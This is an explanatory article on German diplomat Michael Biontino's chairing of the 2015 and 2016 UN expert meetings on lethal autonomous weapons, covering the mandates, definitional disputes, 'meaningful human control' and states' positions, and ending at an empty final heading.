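# Michael Biontino and the UN expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons, 2015 and 2016

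## Who is Michael Biontino, and what was he asked to chair?

Michael Biontino is a retired German diplomat who chaired two international meetings on lethal autonomous weapons, in April 2015 and April 2016. Both took place at the United Nations in Geneva, under a treaty that bans or restricts particular conventional weapons. Biontino was then Germany's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing body in Geneva where states negotiate arms control treaties. A French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, had chaired the first such meeting in May 2014. States had not given Biontino's meetings the power to negotiate a treaty, but the second agreed to recommend a formal working group on the subject, which states set up in December 2016.

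### The convention

The treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework agreement in force since 1983. Its main text covers general matters such as how a state joins, and five separate protocols contain the actual bans and limits. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015), a press release on the second meeting, this design is meant to let members negotiate a further protocol when a new weapon worries them. The convention had 120 member states then. By mid-2016 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a ban on fully autonomous weapons, counted 123, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

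Supporters' favourite precedent for a ban is Protocol IV, which the CCW's members adopted in 1995 to outlaw blinding laser weapons before they came into use. Delegates brought it up repeatedly in 2014, and Simon-Michel mentioned it when he closed the first meeting.

The difficulty is that a single objecting state can block a decision in the CCW, while the General Assembly decides by majority, as Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament affairs at the UN, pointed out in remarks published by the Carnegie Council. She thought this rule clearly mattered to the states that sent the subject to the CCW. A ban, or even another week of talks, therefore needs the consent of the countries most likely to build the weapons.

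The subject still reached the CCW quickly. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on lethal autonomous robots to the Human Rights Council in May 2013. Twenty states responded, and several, including France, Britain and the United States, wanted the CCW to take up the matter. On 15 November 2013, the CCW's members agreed to hold a first meeting on the subject.

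That meeting was an "informal meeting of experts", as were the two that Biontino chaired. At these meetings states discuss a subject, outside specialists give talks, and the chair writes a summary that nobody else has to endorse. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is a more formal working body that adopts its own report by consensus and can do preparatory work for negotiations. CCW members had used such groups for two decades, on landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions. The groups are usually "open-ended", meaning that non-governmental organisations and any interested state, even one outside the treaty, may attend.

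The campaign wanted a GGE from 2014 onwards, partly because it would show that the talks were meant to produce a result. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that the treaty's Fifth Review Conference, a larger meeting that members hold about every five years, established the group in December 2016.

### The weapons and the vocabulary

The CCW's term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, is generally understood to mean weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2014) noted in May 2014 that there was no internationally agreed definition, and states did not agree on one in 2015 or 2016 either.

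Part of the trouble is deciding where autonomy begins. Boulanin and Grip, in *Humanitarian arms control*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report Sweden's observation that automation and autonomy lie on a continuum, which makes any threshold hard to place. France reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that need no human supervision, which excluded existing automated and remotely controlled weapons. Under that definition autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and most delegations at the 2014 meeting saw them that way. But the American roboticist Ronald Arkin told the same meeting that autonomous weapons, broadly defined, already existed. A state's choice of definition therefore partly determined whether a ban would affect weapons it already had.

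The ICRC suggested that delegates focus on a weapon's "critical functions" (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) instead of trying to draw a line between automated and autonomous. The word "lethal" also caused disagreement. France found it useful for separating human from non-human targets, but the ICRC objected that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and how vulnerable the victim is.

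Two other terms come up constantly. The first is "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep real control over each attack. The British group Article 36 promoted it at the 2014 meeting. The group's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* makes the phrase's appeal fairly clear: it turns attention from how sophisticated the machine is to what a person actually deliberates about and controls. Exactly what it would require was disputed. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording from a 2012 Defense Department directive.

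The second is the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (the campaign group shares its name) requires a state to check whether a new weapon complies with international law. That includes international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Some states thought careful national reviews could deal with much of the problem. The Netherlands described a committee that weighs ethical, technical and social questions as well as legal ones. India was doubtful because states had drafted the provision when humans were central to any use of force.

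### The first meeting, May 2014

Simon-Michel chaired the first meeting from 13 to 16 May 2014, and 87 countries took part. The United Nations (2014) called it "the very first step" by states and international organisations to examine the implications of autonomous weapons. The fullest account is *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014). Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign, so her account is detailed but comes from one side of the argument.

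Eighteen outside experts, all of them men, spoke on technical, ethical, legal and military questions. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. No state said it was developing fully autonomous weapons, though the Czech Republic and Israel spoke of possible advantages.

States adopted nothing, and the only product was the chair's own summary, which was four pages long according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014). Simon-Michel wrote that most delegations thought it too early to attempt a definition or to say where the talks would lead. The options he listed ranged from exchanging information to a moratorium on research and a pre-emptive ban. He also recorded that many delegations thought meaningful human control could be a useful notion, while others wanted to study it further. *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, an article from Reaching Critical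 Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, describes this as an "emerging consensus". That seems generous, since Wareham's own notes show India and the United States hesitating to endorse the idea.

Biontino was already involved, because Simon-Michel had asked diplomats from Brazil, Germany, Mali and Sierra Leone to act as "friends of the chair", ambassadors who run single sessions on the chair's behalf. Biontino ran the technical session, which centred on a debate between Arkin and the British roboticist Noel Sharkey. Arkin argued that robots might one day behave more ethically in war than soldiers do, and that a ban would be premature, although he supported a moratorium. Sharkey replied that after decades of research machines still could not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants, and that no formula could weigh military advantage against civilian deaths.

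On the last morning, Biontino summed up the session, reporting that there was no "ready-made, generally accepted definition" of an autonomous system. He had found a widespread understanding that some sort of human control should always remain, but no clear idea of what that control should look like. Both problems were still unresolved when he became chair.

He also spoke for Germany that week. Boulanin and Grip cite two statements he made in that role, one on legal questions on 14 May and one in the closing session on 16 May. Readers of the record therefore need to check in which capacity he was speaking each time.

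### Biontino's career

Biontino belongs to the European Leadership Network, a security policy network. *Michael Biontino*, the profile on its site, dates most of his earlier postings by events rather than by year. He served in Iran during its war with Iraq, in Moscow during perestroika and German unification, in New York while Germany sat on the Security Council, and at NATO in Brussels during the alliance's enlargement. He was also posted to Addis Ababa and worked in the arms control department of the Foreign Office in Berlin.

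Autonomous weapons were a small part of his work in Geneva. In 2015 he led negotiations for the German delegation at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2016 he chaired the Committee of the Whole at the Biological Weapons Convention's review conference, and in 2017 he was president of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. From 2016 to 2018 he coordinated meetings of the Conference on Disarmament on banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons and on assuring states without nuclear arms that nobody will use such arms against them.

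Published records give only approximate dates for Biontino's time in the Geneva post. Hoffmann addressed the Conference on Disarmament as Germany's permanent representative on 12 February 2013 (Hoffmann, *Statement*, 2013), so Biontino arrived after that. He was representing Germany in Geneva by May 2014, and a delegate list from the United Nations (2015) gives his full title. His coordinating work suggests that he stayed until 2018. Thomas Göbel held the post by September 2021 (Permanent Representation of Germany to the Conference on Disarmament, *Ambassador Thomas Göbel*, 2023).

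His last known involvement with autonomous weapons was in August 2017, when he convened an informal German event on the subject. Wareham (2017) opened her remarks there, *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, by thanking him for convening it. He appears to have made no published comment on these weapons since leaving Geneva. His writing in retirement has been about nuclear arms. In 2024 the European Leadership Network published his commentaries on verifying nuclear disarmament and on repairing the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review process.

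### Appointment and mandate

The CCW decided to hold a second meeting at its annual meeting of 13 and 14 November 2014. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, confirms that Ambassador Remigiusz Henczel of Poland chaired the annual meeting. About twenty speakers addressed autonomous weapons, and Reaching Critical Will's *Discussions on deadly weapons* reports that the great majority favoured more informal talks, provided that these went deeper and did not repeat those held in May. India saw no need to change the existing mandate. Russia doubted whether the discussions should continue but did not object, although an objection could have stopped them.

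Henczel proposed five days of informal discussion "with documentation", and nobody spoke against it. The text that states finally adopted allowed "up to five days" and left out documentation.

According to Wareham (2015) in *Report on Activities*, Henczel then consulted member states and appointed Biontino. Biontino had run a session of the first meeting and summarized it for all the participants, which may have helped, though Wareham gives no reasons for the choice.

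UNODA reproduces the two-sentence mandate in full. The experts were to meet between 13 and 17 April 2015 to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" and how these bore on the convention's aims. The chair was to submit to the next annual meeting, on his or her own responsibility, a report "objectively reflecting the discussions held".

The wording is cautious. States could accept the phrase "emerging technologies in the area of" without agreeing that such weapons exist or what they are. The only task is to discuss, and the text does not mention human control, a ban or a future protocol. States had added a day but otherwise changed little since their decision of November 2013, on which Simon-Michel had worked. One new phrase placed the meeting under the "overall responsibility" of the chairperson of the CCW's annual meeting. Ambassador Ravinath Aryasinha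 of Sri Lanka, who was to chair the annual meeting in November 2015, therefore opened the proceedings that April and introduced Biontino.

### What a chair can do

Most of a chair's influence comes before the meeting starts. Biontino consulted governments for months. A few weeks before the meeting, he circulated an annotated programme of work and a "food-for-thought" paper on the issues, both in the official UN languages. He also suggested that states submit their own papers, and Austria, Chile, Cuba, Japan and Pakistan did. Meier (2015), in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, thanked Biontino for the food-for-thought paper in the first minute of his speech. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting* lists that paper under "Germany", an example of how easily the chair is confused with his country.

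By setting the programme, the chair decides which subjects get a session. Biontino later described his aim as giving room "in a balanced way" to every relevant issue. He had also proposed a "more policy-oriented discussion" where appropriate, which the mandate did not require. A chair also chooses the speakers and the friends of the chair, and for 2015 Biontino invited eight ambassadors, including those of Albania and Sri Lanka.

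The report is the chair's own, so delegations do not bargain over each sentence, and the chair can record a view that some of them dislike. Simon-Michel circulated his draft on the final afternoon in 2014, and by CCW custom nobody debated it. The changes he announced were adding the word "informal" to the title and four more countries to the list of participants. But such a report binds no one, and a chair who slanted it would risk irritating states whose consent the next step required.

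A chair can also propose draft text, as Henczel did in November 2014, but others decide what happens to it. Biontino could not extend his own mandate, convene another meeting or create a formal group. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* reports that in November 2015 the member states agreed to hold a third meeting, with Biontino again as chair. Under the 2016 mandate, which UNODA also reproduces, the chair would still report in his personal capacity, but the experts, unlike those at the earlier meetings, "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the Fifth Review Conference to consider.

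## What happened at the April 2015 meeting, and what did his report record?

### Preparation and attendance

In his food-for-thought paper, Biontino set out the issues he wanted delegates to cover, some as questions. Wareham reports that one question was whether there should be a "transparency mechanism" to monitor states' acquisition of lethal autonomous weapons. This was ambitious because states had not agreed what such a weapon was, but it fitted his wish for a discussion closer to policy.

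He also hoped to narrow a dispute left over from 2014. Boulanin (2016) writes in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* that disagreement over where automation ends and autonomy begins had dominated the first technical discussion, and that the chair therefore invited experts to address it. One of them, Marcel Dickow of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, presented a model from a research project that Germany had commissioned.

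Five states sent papers in advance. Reaching Critical Will's list shows that Austria wrote about human control and Chile about human rights and ethics. Cuba and Japan set out their general positions. Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, sent a letter and a paper.

Campaigners wrote to Biontino on 14 January and met him on 26 January. They asked him to make human control a theme of every session and not to repeat the all-male panels of 2014. They gave him an eight-page binder listing women who could speak. Ten of the 30 invited speakers in April were women, and only the opening panel was all male. Three of the women (Maya Brehm, Bonnie Docherty and Heather Roff) belonged to the campaign, though they spoke in a personal capacity.

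Wareham counts 90 countries at the meeting, three more than in 2014, including 76 parties to the treaty. Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, counts 88 countries. The campaign sent a delegation of 50.

Biontino chaired Monday's general debate, in which 32 countries spoke, and Friday's discussion of next steps. His eight friends of the chair chaired the other sessions.

| Day | Subject | Friend of the chair | Invited speakers |
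|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | State of the technology | Yvette Stevens (Sierra Leone) | Stuart Russell, Andrea Omicini, Paul Scharre |
| Tuesday | Military reasons; software reliability | Urs Schmid (Switzerland) | Elizabeth Quintana, Heather Roff, Wolfgang Richter, Darren Ansell, Frédéric Vanderhaegen |
| Tuesday | Characteristics of the weapons | Päivi Kairamo (Finland) | Maya Brehm, Neil Davison, Marcel Dickow, Nehal Bhuta |
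| Wednesday | Technology with civilian and military uses | Ahn Youngjip (South Korea) | Pekka Appelqvist, Giovanni Sartor, Jason Millar, Caitríona McLeish, Sibylle Bauer |
| Wednesday | International humanitarian law | Zsuzsanna Horváth (Hungary) | William Boothby, Kathleen Lawand, Eric Talbot Jensen |
| Thursday | Human rights and ethics | Marta Maurás (Chile) | Christof Heyns, Bonnie Docherty, Patrick Lin, Karolina Zawieska |
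| Thursday | General security | Ravinath Aryasinha (Sri Lanka) | Monika Chansoria, Michael Horowitz, Jean-Marc Rickli |
| Friday | Transparency | Filloreta Kodra (Albania) | Sarah Knuckey, Jeroen van den Hoven, Ian Anthony |

### Technology and military uses

Stuart Russell, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, urged states to act soon because the field was advancing rapidly. He called the definition of autonomy "straight-forward", though few of the diplomats would have, and said it should not delay an agreement. He thought inspectors could examine a system's software or hardware to decide whether it allowed meaningful human control. He did not think a ban would hinder beneficial uses of artificial intelligence. He added that his colleagues were working out their own position on a ban because their reputation would suffer if they kept silent.

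Darren Ansell of the University of Central Lancashire warned that software can fail because of missing requirements, faulty code, poor testing, unexpected use or a cyberattack, and that in a weapon any of these could kill people by accident. Ireland's delegation wondered whether a system that can learn might learn something its makers never intended.

The speakers on the military reasons for autonomous weapons saw some advantages: forces could operate in more places, spend less on personnel and get a better picture of the battlefield. They listed more worries than advantages, including systems that do not work together, harm to civilians, arms races, and use by armed groups or by governments against their own people. They also feared that states would intervene abroad more readily.

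The United States described autonomous weapons as a potential "force multiplier" that could spare soldiers some dangers. India's delegation doubted that they would suit the purposes of war. It argued that they would turn Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who saw war as an instrument of policy, "on his head", because it was unclear how a state would know that it had achieved its political aim and should stop fighting.

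Dickow's model was an attempt to measure autonomy instead of arguing about what the word meant. It scored a system on several dimensions, including its sensors, weapons and fault tolerance, and a human's power to steer or veto it. The model did not settle the dispute, but Boulanin observes that delegates now differed less over whether autonomy could be separated from automation than over whether to approach the weapons technically or politically. France and Germany wanted to examine autonomy more closely, while the Netherlands, Ireland and Switzerland thought human control was the more useful starting point.

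### Does existing law suffice?

The invited experts disagreed most sharply on Wednesday afternoon. William Boothby of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Eric Talbot Jensen of Brigham Young University argued that existing humanitarian law could handle autonomous weapons. They rejected a ban or moratorium and recommended national weapons reviews. Kathleen Lawand of the Red Cross also wanted every state to carry out reviews, but she thought the weapons raised too many issues for reviews alone and that different countries might apply the same law inconsistently.

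Britain sided with Boothby and Jensen, seeing "no reason to believe" that the law could not cope with more automation. China's delegation asked them why states had gone on to create the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if weapons reviews were enough. Human Rights Watch made a similar point, saying that military lawyers had also called the earlier bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary.

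India said that existing weapons acquire new functions gradually, so without a definition a state may not know when it has a new weapon that needs a review. Boulanin's research also gives some support to Lawand's worry. He names only ten states with review procedures, and most of the others would have to build theirs from scratch.

Governments also differed on whether a machine could ever follow the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and avoiding disproportionate harm. Supporters of a ban thought it could not. France, Britain and the United States considered it too early to tell, while the Czech Republic and Israel suggested that a machine might do better than a person. Boulanin places Germany among the states with serious doubts, but its delegation was blunter that Wednesday, saying that the technical capability "will not be possible".

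Greece's delegate asked what the legal basis for a ban would be if the weapons complied fully with humanitarian law. Greece could think only of the Martens Clause, the principle that the laws of humanity and the public conscience still apply where no specific rule does, and it doubted that something so general could produce binding new rules. Human Rights Watch thought the clause highly relevant because its objection to the weapons was moral in the first place. Russia called the clause part of customary law, but it had told Boulanin's institute in 2014 that the clause and weapons reviews were already barriers to developing such weapons, which is as much an argument against a new treaty as for one.

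Speakers also disagreed about accountability. Docherty, of Human Rights Watch, argued on Thursday that programmers, manufacturers and soldiers could all escape liability for unlawful deaths. France and Germany shared some of this concern. Ireland and Sweden answered that states remain responsible for the weapons they use, whatever the machine does, and Israel's delegation placed responsibility on the people who develop and use them. These answers do not fully address Docherty's point, which was whether a court could hold any individual to account. Belarus illustrated the problem with the example of a pensioner who puts her cat in the microwave.

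### Human rights, ethics and security

Christof Heyns, whose 2013 report had started the debate, told delegates that an attack can be lawful and still be wrong. A commander may hold back from a lawful attack for moral reasons, and an autonomous weapon would probably remove that option. He also argued that people retain a right to dignity even when they are lawful targets. According to *Rights and responsibilities of humanity*, Acheson's (2015) editorial for Reaching Critical Will, Heyns added that the dignity of those who hand the decision to a machine is also at stake, because it is doubtful that they are still acting as moral agents.

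The American delegation replied that violence to human dignity is part of armed conflict whatever the weapon. Acheson concedes this but insists that being subjected to violence by a machine is particularly inhumane. Canada's delegation asked about the dignity of the people whose lives autonomous weapons might save. Neither side could refute the other, since they disagreed about whether the manner of a killing matters apart from the number of deaths.

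The Holy See delivered a shortened version of a ten-page statement, arguing that weapons outside effective human control would weaken responsibility and dehumanise and depoliticise war, and that these risks were serious enough to consider a prohibition. According to *The ethics of action* (Acheson, 2015), Chile's delegation had made a related point on Monday, that the only restraint on any weapon is people's ability to identify with the human being at the other end.

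Heyns also wanted states to consider uses outside war, and questioned whether "lethal" belonged in the name. The U.S. Delegation (2015), in *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, agreed that human rights law and national law would be vital for policing, border control and crowd control. It also suggested that autonomous weapons might be useful in peacekeeping or deter human rights violations.

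Accounts differ on how far the ethical debate had got by Friday. Acheson, who was arguing for a ban, writes in *Towards a prohibition on autonomous weapons* that delegates "overwhelmingly" treated fully autonomous weapons as a moral line that states should not cross. Boulanin finds that most delegations thought it premature to conclude whether the weapons were fundamentally immoral. Much of the difference is probably because a delegate could dislike the idea of a machine deciding to kill and still not want to settle the matter that week.

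In the security session, Iraq's delegation said that Islamic State had bought armed drones on the black market, and asked how anyone could keep autonomous weapons from terrorists. Pakistan expected such weapons to encourage war. Greece asked whether victims could trace an attack to whoever launched it, and China wanted to hear more about swarms. China had earlier warned that the weapons could upset the strategic balance and that developing countries without them would become the victims. The World Council of Churches said that the meeting had heard very little from the countries likely to be attacked with these weapons.

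### Who wanted a ban, and who did not

Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan repeated their calls for a ban. Wareham adds Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine as new supporters, while Egypt, an earlier supporter, was absent. Ghana said such weapons "must be proscribed before they are fully developed". Croatia, Ireland and Sri Lanka wanted a prohibition to remain an option, and Chile suggested an additional CCW protocol.

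No state said that it was pursuing fully autonomous weapons. Only Israel and the United States explicitly kept open the option of acquiring them. In the general debate, Israel alone suggested that they could have benefits. It asked others to keep "an open mind" and said that prudent use might improve compliance with humanitarian law.

Canada, France, Japan and Britain said they had no plans to acquire such weapons, but none of them supported a ban. What these assurances ruled out depends on how "autonomous" is defined. Britain told the meeting that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist". Boulanin explains that Britain's published doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand a situation as well as a human does. By that definition, Britain was renouncing weapons nobody could build, and it remained free to develop many that other countries would call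 autonomous. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the same meeting that weapons able to select targets without human intervention already existed. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Second multilateral meeting opens* (2015) lists Britain among the countries already using weapons with some degree of autonomy.

### The chair's report

On Friday afternoon the friends of the chair summed up their sessions, and Biontino then presented a draft report. It ran to 27 or 28 pages, about seven times the length of Simon-Michel's. Delegates already knew parts of it because he had delivered sections before each session that week. The final version is UN document CCW/MSP/2015/3, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW 2015 Meeting of Experts on autonomous weapons* lists both versions. Wareham describes how Biontino presented the draft, and Morley quotes from its conclusions.

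In the passage that Morley quotes, Biontino recorded agreement only on procedure: "a general understanding that the debate needs further deepening", and support for the CCW as the right place to continue it. He added that some delegations thought other forums could complement the CCW. He did not name those delegations in that passage, but Wareham's notes show who had raised the idea. Ireland and Sierra Leone wanted human rights bodies to take up the subject too, Brazil mentioned the Human Rights Council, and Mexico did not want to confine the debate to the CCW. China thought that states perhaps could not exclude other forums.

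The chair had less agreement to record about the weapons themselves. Russia's delegation said on Friday that the only common element it had found was that everyone must obey humanitarian law. The chair had to be careful in recording even this, because China had warned the day before that assuming existing law automatically covered an entirely new kind of weapon might legitimise the weapon.

India, Cuba, the United States and others commented on the draft, and Biontino took their feedback. The report was the chair's own document, so the states did not adopt it. On 13 November, Biontino addressed the CCW's annual meeting as chair of the experts' meeting, as Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* shows.

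In the press release that the United Nations issued after the meeting, Biontino said he had wanted to build on the 2014 discussion and to "concentrate on tangible issues that have the potential to lead to common understandings". He concluded that "we have achieved the task set out for us". That is fair given his narrow mandate, but the "tangible issues" had a more mixed reception. On Friday he noted widespread calls to focus on transparency and much interest in weapons reviews, but China, India and Russia thought a focus on transparency premature.

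### How participants judged the week

Nearly everyone praised the meeting's breadth. Guglielmo Tamburrini, speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), one of the campaign's founding groups, thanked the chair for a "rich and informative program" (Tamburrini, 2015, *ICRAC statement on Overarching issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting*). In its closing statement, ICRAC (2015) commended the German ambassador for assembling such distinguished experts. Cuba, which rarely agreed with the Western delegations on other matters that week, also called the meeting "excellent".

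In a statement on the opening day, Human Rights Watch (2015) told delegates that the CCW "is not designed to be a talk shop" and should be working towards a protocol banning the weapons. By Friday, Human Rights Watch (2015) was more positive, calling it "a very good week for the CCW" and the most in-depth discussion diplomats had yet held on the subject. It was pleased partly because so much of the discussion had centred on human control and on its own call for a ban. Campaigners still feared that states would settle for transparency and weapons reviews.

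China's delegation asked for geographical rotation in the choice of chairs, coordinators and experts, and noted how few developing countries were attending. The list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* shows a similar imbalance. Of the 30, only Monika Chansoria, of the Centre for Land Warfare Studies in Delhi, is listed with an institution outside Europe and North America. Heyns, a South African, is listed under his UN title. Biontino had chosen the friends of the chair more widely, with four of the eight from outside Europe, but both chairs so far had been western Europeans. Zambia, speaking on the subject for the first time, asked for money to help more states attend.

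Canada, Finland and Greece asked for a more focused discussion, and Sierra Leone wanted the next meeting to produce results instead of going over the same issues. India's delegation said the experts had been enriching but states might no longer need them: "the key question is not input from outside, but common ground inside". It asked for future meetings to give delegations more time and space to find that common ground.

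## Where did Biontino and Germany stand on human control?

Human control was the likeliest common ground. Wareham reports that two-thirds of the states that spoke in the opening debate of April 2015 mentioned a need for "meaningful or effective or adequate" human control. She reports that fewer states, 18 of the 32 speakers, were interested in the specific concept of "meaningful human control," and that Germany was one of them. (Her footnote names 19 countries, but one of them, Greece, did not speak in that debate.) A government could therefore support human control of weapons without endorsing the campaigners' phrase, and several explained at the two meetings why they did not endorse it.

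### The case for "meaningful human control"

Nash (2014), director of the group Article 36, made the legal argument in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*. Nash told delegates that humanitarian law binds human commanders, who must judge the legality of each attack. New weapons might affect how commanders reach that judgment, but a person always had to make it. On this view, an army cannot rely on having approved a weapon in general.

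Austria devoted its 2015 working paper to the concept of human control and wanted a formal group to examine it. Ireland called the concept "critical", and in August 2016 Keane (2016), speaking for Ireland, said all weapons should remain under "effective human control". Poland preferred to define autonomous weapons by the absence of such control.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 tried to give the phrase some content at the 2016 meeting. Wareham lists his four elements:

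- technology that is predictable and reliable
- accurate information about the objective and the context in which a force uses the weapon
- timely human judgment and action
- a framework for accountability

Biontino proposed defining LAWS as weapons with elements of autonomy that operate without meaningful human control. Delegates would then not need to find a technical threshold between automation and autonomy, but they would have to agree how much of each element was enough.

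Campaigners thought that requiring meaningful human control implied a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Wareham described the requirement and the ban as the positive and negative forms of the same rule. The Netherlands disagreed. In 2016 it announced that it would not support deploying weapons that lacked meaningful human control, but that it could not support even a moratorium. At the same meeting, the Australian expert Jai Galliott argued that people could remain in meaningful control without taking part in the decision to use lethal force, which is nearly the opposite of what Nash meant by the term.

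### Doubts and rival wordings

France acknowledged the "large number" of references to meaningful human control in 2015 but found the notion "too vague". It considered autonomy a more specific subject and suggested looking at predictability. India said its earlier doubts had "deepened", because the idea did not stand on its own and its purpose and implications were unclear. Pakistan, one of the firmest supporters of a ban, was "equally confused". By 2016 it accepted that the term had "gained some traction" and that the term offered an approach to the problem, but not an answer to the technological, legal and moral questions. Russia asked in both years what "meaningful" meant, though it told the 2015 meeting that the human role in decisions should increase as weapons became more autonomous.

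China objected to drawing conclusions from the number of supporters. Its delegation acknowledged that many states liked the concept, but said nobody should assume that the states that hadn't spoken did too. This was a fair warning in a treaty with about 120 members, and a chair could not get far with a majority anyway because decisions required consensus.

The American delegation worried that people might read "meaningful human control" too narrowly and overlook many of the ways a weapon is controlled. It preferred to speak of human judgment during development, acquisition and use, with a commander weighing many factors before employing the weapon. But "appropriate levels" of judgment is also imprecise. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) still urged the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, to define clearly what appropriate human judgment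 means.

Israel put more weight on the early stages. It told the 2015 meeting that people would exercise judgment in research, programming, testing, review and approval, as well as in the decision to use a weapon. It said the weapons "will not actually be making decisions" because they would operate as people had designed and programmed them. By that definition, people could almost never lose control of a weapon. One objection is that a programmer cannot know who will be near the target when the weapon is used years later.

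Switzerland wanted to avoid the adjectives, which it said had "no meaning by themselves". It regarded meaningful human control as an ethical issue, not a legal one. Its 2016 paper started from the tasks that humanitarian law regulates and described LAWS as weapons able to take over such tasks from a person, wholly or partly. States could then ask what was needed to carry out those tasks lawfully. Canada and New Zealand liked this "compliance-based" approach, and Russia called the definition "interesting". The approach would not have satisfied those, such as Heyns, who thought that an attack could be lawful and still wrong.

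### One weapon, three phrases

Suppose a commander launches a weapon that circles over an area for several hours, searches for enemy radar signals and destroys any radar set it finds. The commander knows what kind of object the weapon will attack, but does not choose which radar set it attacks or when.

Moyes's account of meaningful human control would require the commander to know how reliably the weapon recognises a military radar, what else is in the area, and how long that information will stay accurate. A short flight over an empty stretch of coast might meet this requirement, but a long one over a town probably would not. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* says that the task and limits on time and area also matter, but that the type of target is perhaps the most important factor, because the ethical concerns are most acute when a weapon targets people directly. Targeting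 a radar set therefore raises less acute concerns than targeting a soldier, although the radar may have a crew.

The phrase does not define what counts as one attack. If the launch is the attack, a single well-informed decision may be enough. If every strike is a separate attack, Nash's principle seems to require a new human decision for each radar set, and the weapon would lose most of its autonomy.

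Under the American wording, people would have to design and test the weapon properly, and a trained commander would have to decide that launching it suited the situation. Nobody would necessarily have to watch the flight or be able to stop it. The wording leaves open how much judgment is "appropriate" and who decides that. In practice, the state that owns the weapon would probably decide.

In April 2016, states accepted the wording "appropriate human involvement", which is even looser. It covers both an engineer who wrote the weapon's list of radar signals and an operator who confirms every strike, without specifying which is needed. The United States and Article 36 could each read their own view into it, which helps explain why so many governments accepted it.

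The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2016) thought that human involvement in lethal force was essential, whichever adjective states chose to describe it. It suggested asking what role people would still want if they had all the technology they could imagine. In the radar example, a perfect sensor would remove the worry about hitting the wrong thing, but not the objection to a machine making the choice at all.

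### What Biontino did with the dispute

In 2015 Biontino included meaningful human control in the session on the weapons' characteristics, alongside the Red Cross's "critical functions". His 2016 agenda, published by UNODA (2016), listed "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" separately for the same afternoon. Delegates were to refine each concept and look for ways to put it into practice. Moyes spoke at the session, and the United States explained its own wording there in a three-page statement.

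Biontino opened the 2016 meeting by telling delegates that their views were converging on some points. One was that nobody should hand lethal force over to machines "without possibility of human intervention". This principle is modest, since an operator who could call off the radar-hunting weapon but was not watching it would satisfy it while hardly having meaningful control. It is stricter than the American wording in one respect, because it seems to rule out a weapon that nobody can recall.

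During the week, Biontino consulted states on draft recommendations. Wareham, who attended for the campaign, asked them to keep clear language on human control. The agreed text instead affirms the "critical importance" of "views on appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force". Biontino called this a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment, while Wareham calls the phrase "awkward".

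Both descriptions seem right. "Appropriate" came from the American formula, while "involvement" avoided a choice between control and judgment. Israel had already used a similar expression, "the appropriate degree of human involvement", in 2015 as a general label for the competing phrases. States had agreed only that views on the matter were important, not that any particular kind of involvement was necessary. The compromise lasted, since the United Nations report on the formal group's creation says the group was to adhere to the 2016 recommendations.

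Biontino's own report, which did not need anyone's consent, was more direct. He presented it on 1 September 2016 at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. According to Roele (2016) in *CCW Report*, Biontino's report recognised that "designating decisions of life and death to a machine is unacceptable" and called for further work on meaningful and effective human control.

### Germany's own position

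Germany stated its position most clearly on 17 April 2015, when its delegation said that Germany would not accept an autonomous system making life-and-death decisions alone, "without any possibility for a human intervention". It said that developing or acquiring LAWS was "therefore excluded". This went further than the positions of Britain and France, which said they had no plans for such weapons.

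Germany's commitment was still narrow. It ruled out systems that decide "solely" by themselves and allow no intervention, and it told the same session that such systems did not exist. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) wrote in 2019 that air defences already selected and engaged targets without human intervention, though in simple and clearly structured surroundings. On a strict reading of its 2015 statement, Germany could keep those defences as long as a person could intervene.

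Germany doubted that machines could ever comply with humanitarian law, but it was not among the 14 states that the campaign counted as supporting a ban by the end of the 2016 meeting. It concentrated on national weapons reviews. In 2016 its delegation described a permanent steering group in the defence ministry that carries out these reviews, and circulated a paper with examples.

### The argument over transparency

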